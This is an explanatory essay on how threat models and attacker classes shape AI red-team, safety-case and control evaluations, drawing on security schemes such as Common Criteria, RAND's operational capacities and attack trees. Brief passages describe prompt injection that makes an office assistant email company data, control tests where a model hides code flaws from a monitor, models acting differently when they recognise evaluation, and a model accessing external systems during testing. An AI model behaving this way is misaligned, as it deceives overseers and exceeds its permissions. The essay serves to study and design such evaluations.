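# How assumptions about attackers shape AI red-team and control evaluations

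## Attackers, red teams and control evaluations

AI red teaming tests an artificial intelligence system by attacking it. People or programs act as someone who wants to misuse the system, for example by getting it to help with a cyberattack or hand over private data. The developer uses what they find to decide whether the system is fit for release and what protections it needs. The name comes from military war games, which in the United States set "blue teams" against an enemy "red team". Computer security adopted the term for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular network, and AI developers took it from there, according to an account of a December 2024 workshop by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. "Breaking" an AI model is less clearly defined than breaking into a network, and the workshop's participants acknowledged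 that the field had no settled best practice for AI red teaming.

Every red-team or control evaluation starts from a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what the testers assume those attackers can do. In one example from CSET's survey of red-teaming tools, an AI office assistant can read and send a company's email. Attackers who know something about the system plant hidden instructions in messages so that the assistant will email them the company's data.

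A threat model usually treats many possible attackers as one. An attacker class is a group of attackers that the testers regard as alike in skill, resources, access, knowledge and time, such as lone beginners with little money. The research organisation RAND defines five such classes, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. An excluded attacker is anyone the threat model leaves out, by decision or by oversight.

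A red team is the group of people or programs that stand in for real attackers during a test, such as contractors with a record of talking chatbots out of their rules. They usually attack a safeguard, which is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a filter that blocks a dangerous request before the model answers it. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would hold if the model itself tried to defeat them. In a simple one, testers instruct a model to hide a flaw in the software it is writing, and count how often a monitoring program catches it.

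### Three questions a test can ask

Evaluators can test what a model can do, whether its safeguards would stop a human who wants to misuse it, or whether those safeguards would stop the model itself from causing harm. People often conflate these questions. CSET's workshop found that the line between red teaming and capability elicitation (testing a system to learn what it can do) was particularly unclear, and that many people used the terms interchangeably.

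A capability test may not involve any safeguards. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has not trained to refuse, and give it whatever tools bring out its full ability. They consider the attacker afterwards, when they judge how much that ability would help a particular actor. They usually measure this as uplift, which is how much the model improves the actor's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools the actor already has. For example, an answer that any specialist knows may give a beginner substantial uplift, but it gives a specialist none.

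Tests of safeguards against human misuse assume that the attacker is a person outside the system who types requests. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. CSET suggests that these tests should perhaps always include a version of the same model without safeguards, so that testers can tell whether the model refused a request or was unable to fulfill it.

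In a control evaluation, the attacker is the model itself. A model that writes code or does other tasks for a company holds passwords and permissions for its work, so it resembles an insider, an attacker with legitimate access. Evaluators assume that the model is hostile and leave open whether it really is. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, covers that question separately under "propensity", which is what a model tends to do by default.

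Evidence that a safeguard stops outside misusers does not show that it stops the model itself from misbehaving. A filter may keep every outsider away from a model's knowledge of hacking and still not prevent the model from using that knowledge on its own. Current practice reflects this difference, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats the containment of models during research, the monitoring of models that staff use internally, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after public release as separate tasks. Three months earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company had tightened its research systems because an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, a kind of failure that can occur without an outside misuser.

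### From assumption to verdict

An assumption about the attacker affects the final verdict through five steps. The developer chooses the attacker, lists the paths open to that attacker, gives the testers means that match the attacker's, measures how well they do, and generalises from the result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through all five steps for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's safety case concludes that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a stated threshold.

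Their attacker is a "novice", an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Someone counts as making an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on it. Experts then narrow a broad danger to a specific pathway and write the harmful requests a novice on that pathway would need to make to the assistant.

The red team tries to get those requests answered. Clymer and colleagues say it should have at least the same means as the novice. Its members can word requests however they like and start with the easiest ones. They can search the internet, and they have a budget to buy evasion techniques on black markets, as a novice might. The developer hires contractors for their skill at getting around safeguards and pays them a bonus for success. The contractors should hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder would gain if the model passes.

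The evaluation plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time each tester spends on evasion. Graders score every answer between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer only tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their total. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

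The last step converts hours into an estimate of risk. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts by the expected damage from a success and by the average chance of success, given how long novices are willing to persist. In this calculation, safeguards slow novices down. Suppose a novice with the unguarded model would get through 100 useful requests in ten days, and the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards for those requests takes another twenty days. The novice would then need 30 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 10, and many novices will have given up by then. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant from the risk with the guarded assistant, and compares the difference with the threshold.

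The developer keeps testing after release and allows itself a month to correct a deployment whose risk is rising. In a simulation with example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after the appearance of a method that completely defeated the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is useful here because it makes every step of the reasoning explicit, including the steps that no measurement supports.

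Two of the written claims determine which attackers the evaluation considers. The first, which a developer can check, is that red team members are on average more competent than individual novices and have competitive resources and good incentives. The second is that the assistant cannot add risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along the chosen pathway, and the evidence for it is expert assessment of the capability tests. This second claim excludes a well-funded group of specialists before red teaming begins, and nothing the red team does later can show that excluding them was a mistake.

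The safety case also leaves out the model itself as a possible attacker. It depends on the model behaving the same way in testing as in use, and Clymer and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: a model is unlikely to have goals that helping novices would serve, and language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through testing. The second reason is weaker now. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that some leading models recognise when they are being evaluated and act differently, which has already confounded some evaluations. The first reason may well still hold, but it is a judgement about the model's motives, which the red team's curves don't measure.

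### Lockpicks or personnel files

CSET illustrates the third step, equipping the testers, with the example of a bank that hires a red team to test its vault's security. If the bank worries most about burglars who get past its physical defences, it may give the team lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about someone persuading an employee to open the vault, it may provide personnel files instead. Either test is reasonable, but the choice of equipment largely determines whether the team can find weak locks or trusting staff. The bank may therefore gain a false sense of security if the team fails to open the vault.

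The example also shows a limit of the rule that testers should have means equal to or greater than the attacker's. The rule assumes that if a stronger attacker fails, a weaker one will too. This holds when the stronger attacker has more time or money for the same method of attack, but not when the two use different methods. Testing a bank with the best lock-picker in the country doesn't show how its staff would respond to a plausible stranger. CSET notes that carrying lockpicks could even hinder a test of the staff, because employees might find them suspicious.

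AI systems have the same split. With the office assistant, for example, a tool that plants hidden instructions in emails tests whether an outsider can trick the assistant into leaking data. It does not fully represent the danger that the assistant, working for a well-meaning employee, destroys part of the company's computer systems on its own. CSET looked at 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly, and concluded that each tool's design amounts to a built-in threat model. Garak, a ready-made test suite from the chip company NVIDIA, centres on hostile instructions in abnormal formats. A team that chooses Garak for convenience also adopts its assumptions about the attacker, perhaps without noticing.

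### What a pass leaves open

A defence that passes a test has faced only the attacker the testers modelled. This is the central difficulty with red-team results, and it affects passes far more than failures. If the team breaks the defence using means that a real attacker could have, the defence has a weakness, whatever else the testers assumed. If the team fails, there may still be a weakness where nobody looked. Casper and Mindermann describe the worst behaviour that testers find as typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

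Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates the point with a calculation. Suppose a model is given 520 harmful prompts and answers none of them. One hypothesis is that it gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000, and the other is that it does so for one in 2,000. The probability of the test result is 0.999^520 under the worse hypothesis and 0.9995^520 under the better one, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds should still put the chance of the worse hypothesis at about 44 percent. If the rates were ten times as high, one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would bring that chance down to about 7 percent. A pass can therefore be good evidence about harms common enough to have shown up in the test, and Kaur argues against critics who treat such tests as nearly worthless.

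Kaur adds that those rates depend not only on the model but also on the threat model and on how the testers elicit bad behaviour, score it and sample. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on the gap between the red team's success rate against an unsafe system and its success rate against a safe one. If it breaks nine in ten unsafe systems and one in ten safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If the two rates are equal, a failure is no evidence either way.

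In the bank example, the test excludes attackers who talk their way in. The lock-picking team is equally likely to succeed whether or not the staff are gullible, so the ratio for the hypothesis that a smooth talker could get in is exactly 1. It would still be 1 after a thousand failed burglaries. A larger test helps detect rare harms only on paths the testers have tried.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly treats red-team results as estimates of a quantity defined only for a stated threat model. A 5 percent success rate is meaningless unless the reader knows who the attackers were and what they had to work with.

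### Why testers have to choose

Evaluators lack the time and money to test against every attacker. Each path needs its own experts, list of requests and equipment, and testing even one can use up a budget. Kaur calculates that if 100,000 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the result shifts the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. CSET adds that most exercises cover a single model on its own because testers' time and capacity are limited, although many of the harms that worry people arise in the larger systems around it.

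Developers also cannot avoid choosing an attacker by assuming the strongest conceivable one. The bank faces different attackers, and no single one is the strongest. An attacker without limits defeats every defence, so assuming one does not help the developer choose between defences. Overstating the attacker can also make an evaluation too conservative, and Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

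Designers therefore limit what an attacker may do. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model that its developers trained to attack other models. It may alter one result that the target receives from a tool, such as a single web search result, or a few unimportant files. It may not touch privileged files, including the user's standing instructions to the target. The developers usually fix where the attack is inserted, so that the attacker gains nothing from moves outside the rules. They are generous in other respects, and sometimes let the attacker see the target's full record of work after an attack. They describe the result as a realistic attacker, and it may be one, but they chose to exclude attackers who have already gained control of the user's instruction files.

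*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red teaming with the older practice of red teaming in computer security, finds that AI red teams often concentrate on the model alone and ignore easier ways to reach the same goal, or speculate about threats without evidence of what real attackers do. It recommends using explicit, specific threat models to set priorities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly advises developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to name the attackers they have considered and the assumptions they have made when they state what their safeguards must achieve. Without those details, a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out cyberattacks could refer to a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service, and evidence that the safeguards stop the teenager may be no evidence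 that they would stop the intelligence service.

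## How security practice sorts attackers into classes

Security engineers were sorting attackers into classes, from teenagers to intelligence services, long before anyone tested AI models. They do this to decide how much protection something needs, whether it is a bank card or an army radio. They describe possible attackers by some combination of skill, money, equipment, access, inside knowledge, time and tolerance of risk.

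Access and inside knowledge are easy to confuse. An attacker has access if they can reach the system, as a cleaner can enter a server room, and inside knowledge if they know how it works, as an engineer still does a year after leaving the company. Risk tolerance is how much danger of detection or punishment an attacker will accept. A burglar who fears prison avoids attacks that leave traces, while an intelligence officer working from a government building in their own country may hardly care about leaving them.

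Some of these qualities can replace others. An attacker with money can buy equipment, hire skilled people, and bribe someone for access. The main classification schemes differ in which qualities they record and how they combine them.

### IBM's three classes

One early scheme came from IBM engineers building tamper-resistant hardware for bank transactions. *Transaction Security System* (Abraham et al., 1991) sorts attackers into three classes. Class I attackers are "clever outsiders", who are often very intelligent but do not know the system well and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one. Class II attackers are "knowledgeable insiders", who have specialised technical training, understand parts of the system and can potentially reach most of it. Class III attackers are "funded organisations", which can assemble teams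 of specialists, buy the most advanced tools and design elaborate attacks.

Abraham and colleagues noted that a funded organisation may recruit Class II insiders for its team. This makes the ranking plausible, since an organisation that can hire an insider can do whatever the insider can. Class II itself is harder to justify because it assumes that people with access also have training. A bank clerk who holds the keys to the machine room but knows nothing about electronics belongs to none of the three classes. The scheme also has no figures for time or money, so two engineers could easily disagree about where a given attacker belongs.

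### Scoring the attack

The Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying products such as smartcards and firewalls, score the same qualities numerically. Evaluators at testing laboratories find possible attacks on a product and score each one for its "attack potential", the effort needed to carry it out. Participating governments recognise each other's certificates. The point values here come from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' manual. Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists it as the current version, with the latest corrections mandatory, while ISO (2026) published a new edition of the matching international standard in May.

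| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
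| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The evaluator adds the points. A total of 0 to 9 means the attack needs only "Basic" potential, 10 to 13 means "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High". Developers choose how strong an attacker their product should resist, on a scale from VAN.1 to VAN.5. A product fails at VAN.5 if any successful attack scores below 25. The threshold is 20 at VAN.4, 14 at VAN.3, and 10 at VAN.1 and VAN.2.

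Suppose an evaluator finds a way to extract a secret key from a device. The attack takes six weeks (7 points) and needs one expert (6), documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), two or three weeks with the device (4) and laboratory tools that a determined person can buy (4). The total is 24, which is rated High, so the device would fail at VAN.5 and pass at VAN.4.

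If someone then publishes the documents together with software that automates most of the work, a proficient person (3) can carry out the attack in two weeks (2) with public information (0), the same access (4) and the same tools (4). The total falls to 13, and the device would also fail at VAN.3, although nobody has changed it. The manual notes that free attack tools can make up for a lack of expertise.

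The manual's example is a login code of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 4567. The worst case is a four-digit code, which has 5,040 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. A lockout limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding the code takes 42 hours on average. A layman with ordinary equipment could do it, and the manual gives the attack 1 point. It also describes the attacker's access as "easy", which should add another point under its own table. The attack is trivial at either score, but the example shows how much judgement goes into the scoring.

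The Common Criteria manual acknowledges that nobody has proved the values mathematically and that evaluators may need to adjust them for different technologies. Smartcard evaluators use different values. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides by the secure-chip industry body GlobalPlatform, compares the two scales. Smartcard evaluators score discovering an attack separately from using it, and more than four months' work earns 6 points for discovery and 10 for use. Separate scores are useful when an attack takes one team a lot of effort to discover but others can then repeat it with little effort.

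An attacker's motivation and tolerance of risk barely affect the total score. The manual defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but its table gives no points for motivation because evaluators can rarely use it to work out how likely an attack is. Risk tolerance counts only through access, since a long attack may increase the chance of detection.

The chosen level also determines how hard the evaluator looks for weaknesses. Under the manual, evaluators are expected to know the details of conference papers or university theses about attacks only from VAN.3 upwards. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency that runs the national certification scheme, says that evaluators will typically not recognise weaknesses that need very high attack potential to exploit. A VAN.2 evaluator therefore has to report leftover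 weaknesses only from the next band up, Enhanced-Basic. The certificate omits what stronger attackers could do partly because the evaluator did not look for it.

### Levels for factories and tiers for armed forces

IEC 62443, a family of standards for the control systems of factories and power plants, defines four security levels by the type of attacker. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 covers attackers with the same means and skills but extensive resources and high motivation.

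Plant owners divide a site into zones and set a target level for each. Within a zone, they can also set different levels for seven kinds of requirement, such as user authentication, confidentiality and availability. A zone that controls a pump might need level 3 for the integrity of its commands but only level 1 for confidentiality, because knowing the pump's speed would not help an attacker much. Although owners can vary the defence in this way, the attacker's qualities still rise together from one level to the next. The definitions also leave out whether the attacker works at the plant.

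In its 2013 report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, the Defense Science Board, a US military advisory panel, sorted attackers into six tiers by what they can do with weaknesses in software and hardware. Attackers in Tiers I and II mostly exploit weaknesses that are already public, those in Tiers III and IV discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI create weaknesses in systems that were otherwise well protected. Within each pair, the higher tier has more experience, organisation or scale. Tier I attackers run tools that other people wrote, and Tier IV consists of well-funded criminal or state teams. Only a few states belong to Tiers V and VI.

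The Board's example of a top-tier operation predates the internet. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen electric typewriters altered by Soviet agents reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, where they transmitted almost every keystroke to a listening post. American security staff had assumed that the Soviets used only audio bugs. Even after an allied service warned the Americans, about 25 engineers working six days a week took several months to recover the machines and find the alteration.

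The tiers helped the Board decide how to allocate protection. It concluded that defending every military system against the most advanced attackers was neither feasible nor affordable, and proposed isolating a small part of the force, perhaps 20 aircraft out of several hundred, and protecting it to the highest standard. The rest would get defences against low- and middle-tier attackers.

The Board also made two observations that weaken its ranking. Capable attackers use the simplest technique that will work, partly to hide among the many low-tier attacks, so a crude attack may come from a capable attacker. States may lend their capabilities to criminal groups or other proxies. A middle-tier group can then carry out top-tier attacks, and a defender who counts only the group's own staff and money will underestimate it.

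### RAND's five classes

RAND developed its classes for a narrower purpose, protecting the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024) calls its classes operational capacities because they describe the resources behind a particular operation, whoever carries it out. An intelligence agency that spends only a few days on a minor target may fall into a low class for that operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to other secrets.

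| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access, or an insider's access |
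| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

By definition, each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that combining funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale is a simplification. It defends the scale as a common vocabulary for companies and policymakers, who otherwise have no easy way to compare one company's security with another's.

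To find out what each class could do, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that were not public. The vast majority had been used in the real world.

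RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, industry figures, staff of AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most gave feedback on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of single scores, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. It overruled experts only where known cases contradicted them, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a class that had already carried it out.

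A score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available protections. To count, the attack must bring the attacker closer to the weights, and the attacker must be willing to carry it out despite the cost and risk. The score therefore combines ability with tolerance of risk, and a reader cannot separate the two. Each score describes the member of the class most capable of that particular attack.

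A low chance of success per attempt can become a high chance over many attempts. If each operation has a 5 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The ratings are most certain for ordinary computer intrusions by weaker attackers. Experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, and about spying, physical intrusion and compromised suppliers. They agreed that little was known about attacks specific to AI. RAND thinks the scores may underestimate the strongest attackers, because most state operations it heard about never became public. Budgets can also make these attackers look weaker than they are, because a software flaw that costs $500,000 to find or buy costs a state very little to use again.

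The scores then help determine the defences. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number, though for SL5 it claims only that a system could plausibly do so. RAND places a measure against an attack in the lowest level whose class scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so the measures specific to those vectors appear only in the top two levels. RAND adjusted the levels in further rounds with experts, since some measures depend on others and good security needs several layers.

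Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. The report lists 44 vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as a former employee's knowledge or a glance at someone's screen. Twenty experts, half of them remotely, contributed to a workshop in May 2025. They gave yes-or-no judgements on feasibility, and the researchers combined these judgements into a five-point score.

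The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and deceiving staff. These work mainly because the defender makes mistakes. This undermines one assumption in the Defense Science Board's scheme, which mentions human agents only at Tier VI. An amateur can hear a secret from a talkative researcher, even though a state may be better at recruiting a spy. For attacks like these, the attacker's class is a poor predictor of success.

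The later report also separates the ability to steal a secret from the ability to use it. Someone who steals a training method needs computing power, data and engineers to benefit from it. An amateur thief may have none of these, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the thief could sell the method to an organisation that has them. Defenders therefore have reason to guard against weak attackers, even those who could not use the secret themselves.

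### How cryptographers avoid classes

Cryptographers mostly do without this sorting. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A century later, the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao analysed protocols against an attacker who controls the whole network. This attacker can read, block, alter and forge any message, and may also be a legitimate user. Under these assumptions, every attacker knows the design and has access to the network, so neither can be used to tell attackers apart.

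Modern definitions treat skill and money similarly, allowing the attacker any feasible computation. This usually means any procedure whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length *n*. A scheme is secure if every such attacker, including one using an attack nobody has invented yet, has only a negligible advantage over guessing. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive polynomial *p*, it is below 1/*p*(*n*) once *n* is large enough.

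A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a trillion every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, and an attacker with a million such machines would still need 10^13 years. If there is no better attack than trying keys, a teenager and an intelligence service would both fail, so the designer doesn't need to know which of them is attacking. That condition matters because most security proofs in cryptography rest on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard.

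Cryptographers distinguish attackers who can only intercept messages from those who can also have messages of their choice encrypted. They can soundly rank the second group as stronger because it can do everything the first group can.

The approach rarely extends to a whole system. It needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do and what counts as a break, and no such statement exists for a company's staff, suppliers and buildings. A longer key does not protect against an armed break-in, and the Defense Science Board accepted that almost any target might fall to Tier VI methods given enough time. Even within a single product, the Common Criteria manual separates the cryptographic algorithm from the device that runs it. Evaluators leave weaknesses in the algorithm out of the vulnerability assessment but still score attacks on the device, such as measuring its power consumption to learn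 the key.

Encryption can protect a stored copy of a model's weights, but the company has to decrypt them to run the model. The model's behaviour is harder to secure. Developers use examples to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but no current method can show that a large language model will refuse every wording of such a request. An attacker also doesn't have to solve a known hard mathematical problem to find a wording that gets past the refusals. More time and money may well let an attacker succeed, so Clymer and colleagues had to specify how much their novice could spend and how long the novice would keep trying.

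Testers can apply Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker knows the defence to AI systems. They give the red team a description of the safeguards and let it design its attacks around them, which makes the attacks adaptive. Testers then don't have to guess how much the attacker knows about the defence, but they still have to choose the red team's skill, time, money and access.

### Several qualities on one scale

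Many real attackers are strong in different ways, but a single scale has to rank one above another. A criminal group, for example, may have more skill and money than an employee but less access and time.

An office administrator at a technology company who wants to steal or sabotage something might have no technical training and a few hundred dollars to spend. But her badge opens most doors, she handles documents that only a few people may see, and she can wait a year for the right moment. The five schemes classify her very differently.

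| Scheme | Where the administrator fits |
|---|---|
| IBM | Nowhere: she has the access of Class II without its technical training |
| Common Criteria | Her attack could score 30, Beyond High |
| IEC 62443 | About level 2 by skill and resources, with no allowance for her access |
| Defense Science Board | Tier I by technical skill, although human agents appear only at Tier VI |
| RAND | OC3, as an insider, although her skill and budget match OC1 |

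The Common Criteria give the strangest result, because a product could pass at the highest level with a weakness that this administrator can exploit. Her attack scores 30 points: 19 for taking more than six months, 11 for needing critical knowledge, and none for unlimited access, ordinary equipment or no expertise. The points measure how hard it would be for an outsider to obtain things that she already has. The manual partly remedies this by letting developers specify the attacker's individual qualities instead of choosing a band. If they assume that the attacker already knows the secret documents, the same attack scores 19 and the product fails at VAN.4 and VAN.5.

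The sum also hides differences between outsiders. A layman who needs three months scores 10, and so does an expert with specialised equipment who needs a day. Both attacks are Enhanced-Basic, but changing passwords weekly might stop only the first. The manual also warns that weaknesses that are each hard to exploit alone may be easier to exploit together. GlobalPlatform's slides list attacks made up of several parts as "not really considered".

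RAND is more open about how it classifies insiders. It places them in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore includes both sets of measures. Grouping the two is sensible for building a defence, but it makes OC3 a poor description of any one attacker. The feasibility scores combine the syndicate's tools with the employee's access, and few real attackers have both. A red team needs at least two different tests to represent OC3, so RAND asks SL3 organisations to test insider threats as well as hire an elite external team.

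The placement has a more serious consequence at SL2, whose threat model leaves out insiders. A company that expects only lone professional hackers might reasonably aim for that level, but RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system there. By deciding which outside hackers to defend against, the company has also excluded its own employees from its threat model, possibly without anyone discussing them. Outsiders can pose the same risk by using an employee's access, as Lapsus$, a hacking group with teenage members, showed at several large companies.

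Describing every attacker by a full profile would produce too many combinations to test. Seven qualities with four levels each give 4^7, or 16,384. Most of these combinations are also unlikely, since people with large budgets usually have good equipment and skilled colleagues. Ranked classes work reasonably well for budget, equipment and skill, which tend to rise together, but badly for access, inside knowledge and patience, which an employee can have without money or technical skill.

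AI developers now refer to the levels in RAND's report in their security policies. Nuclear regulators instead list the attackers a plant must withstand in a document called a "design basis threat". A developer can combine the two approaches by naming a class and then listing attackers to add or exclude. For example, if a policy covers "OC2, and any employee or contractor with a badge", the red team must also test attacks by someone already in the building.

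## How attack trees turn an assumed attacker into a verdict

After choosing the attackers for a threat model, an analyst works out whether any of them could succeed, commonly by using an attack tree. This is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into alternative and jointly required steps. The analyst estimates how much money and skill each step needs and compares the estimates with what the attacker has. If the attacker has the means to complete some combination of steps that reaches the goal, the analyst judges the system insecure against that attacker. The arithmetic is simple, so it is easy to see how much the verdict on a building or a computer depends on assumptions about the attacker.

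### Alternatives and joint steps

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a security version of fault trees, the diagrams engineers already used to trace how machines break down. Its example is a safe. The goal of opening the safe is at the top, and below it are four alternatives: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. Some of these divide further. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it.

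The analyst assigns a cost to each of the lowest steps in the tree and works upwards. A goal that can be reached in several ways costs as much as the cheapest one, and a goal that requires several steps together costs their sum. In Schneier's example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would still cost only $60,000, because threatening the person would then be cheaper than bribing them.

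Schneier points out that the attacker's character determines which branches matter. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison, but bored graduate students who study a system's security will rarely bribe or blackmail anyone. He also suggests that an owner whose safe holds $100,000 may only need to worry about attacks that cost less than that. Using this cut-off also means assuming that the attacker values the contents no more than the owner does, but a rival or a spy may value them more.

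Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave the method a mathematical definition. They treat a tree as a list of complete attacks, each of which is a collection of steps, and ignore the order of the steps and the layout of the branches. For a tree *T*, the cheapest attack and the lowest skill that is enough for some attack are:

cost(*T*) = min over attacks *A* in *T* of the sum of cost(*s*) over the steps *s* in *A*

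skill(*T*) = min over attacks *A* in *T* of the maximum of skill(*s*) over the steps *s* in *A*

The second formula uses a maximum where the first uses a sum, because an attack needs only as much skill as its hardest step. Analysts can calculate both values branch by branch without listing every attack. This works for cost because 5 + min(3, 4) equals min(5 + 3, 5 + 4).

The shortcut fails for some other quantities, including the cost of defence. Suppose an attack needs step X and either Y or Z, and blocking X, Y and Z costs 5, 3 and 4 respectively. The calculation up the tree compares blocking X for 5 with blocking both Y and Z for 7, and takes the lower cost, 5. The calculation from the list of attacks adds the lowest cost of stopping each one, which is 3 for "X and Y" (by blocking Y) and 4 for "X and Z" (by blocking Z), and gives 7. This total is too high because blocking X would stop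 both attacks.

In *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, Lenin, Willemson and Sari (2014) exclude attacks that are beyond a particular attacker by adding a profile with a budget, a skill level and an amount of available time. An attack stays in the analysis only if its total cost fits the budget and no single step exceeds the attacker's skill or time. They argue that an analyst who uses no profile is assuming an attacker who can do everything in the tree. The time check compares each step separately with the time available. This suits their model, in which the attacker launches all the steps at once, but an attack whose steps must happen in sequence could pass the check and still take too long.

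### Reading a paper file

Suppose someone wants to read a paper file that a company keeps in an office safe. An analyst finds three paths.

| Path | Steps | Cost | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Force the safe | $30,000 | Expert |
| B | Bribe an employee | $20,000 | Novice |
| C | Persuade a clerk, and disable an alarm | $2,000 for the clerk, $5,000 for the alarm | Novice for the clerk, expert for the alarm |

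The company's threat model assumes a novice with $10,000. Path A is too difficult and too expensive for this attacker. Path B needs no expertise but costs twice the budget. Path C costs only $7,000 but requires disabling the alarm, which the novice can't do. The analyst therefore concludes that the file is safe from this attacker. An expert with the same $10,000 could use Path C.

The analyst has to check cost and skill together for each path. The cheapest attack in the tree costs $7,000, and the least demanding one needs only a novice. The attacker meets both requirements, but they belong to different paths, so an analyst who calculated them separately would wrongly conclude that the novice could read the file. Deleting unaffordable steps one at a time is also risky, because an attacker with $10,000 can afford either of two $6,000 steps but not both. Mauw and Oostdijk point out that Schneier's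 informal way of deleting branches is valid only for some kinds of test.

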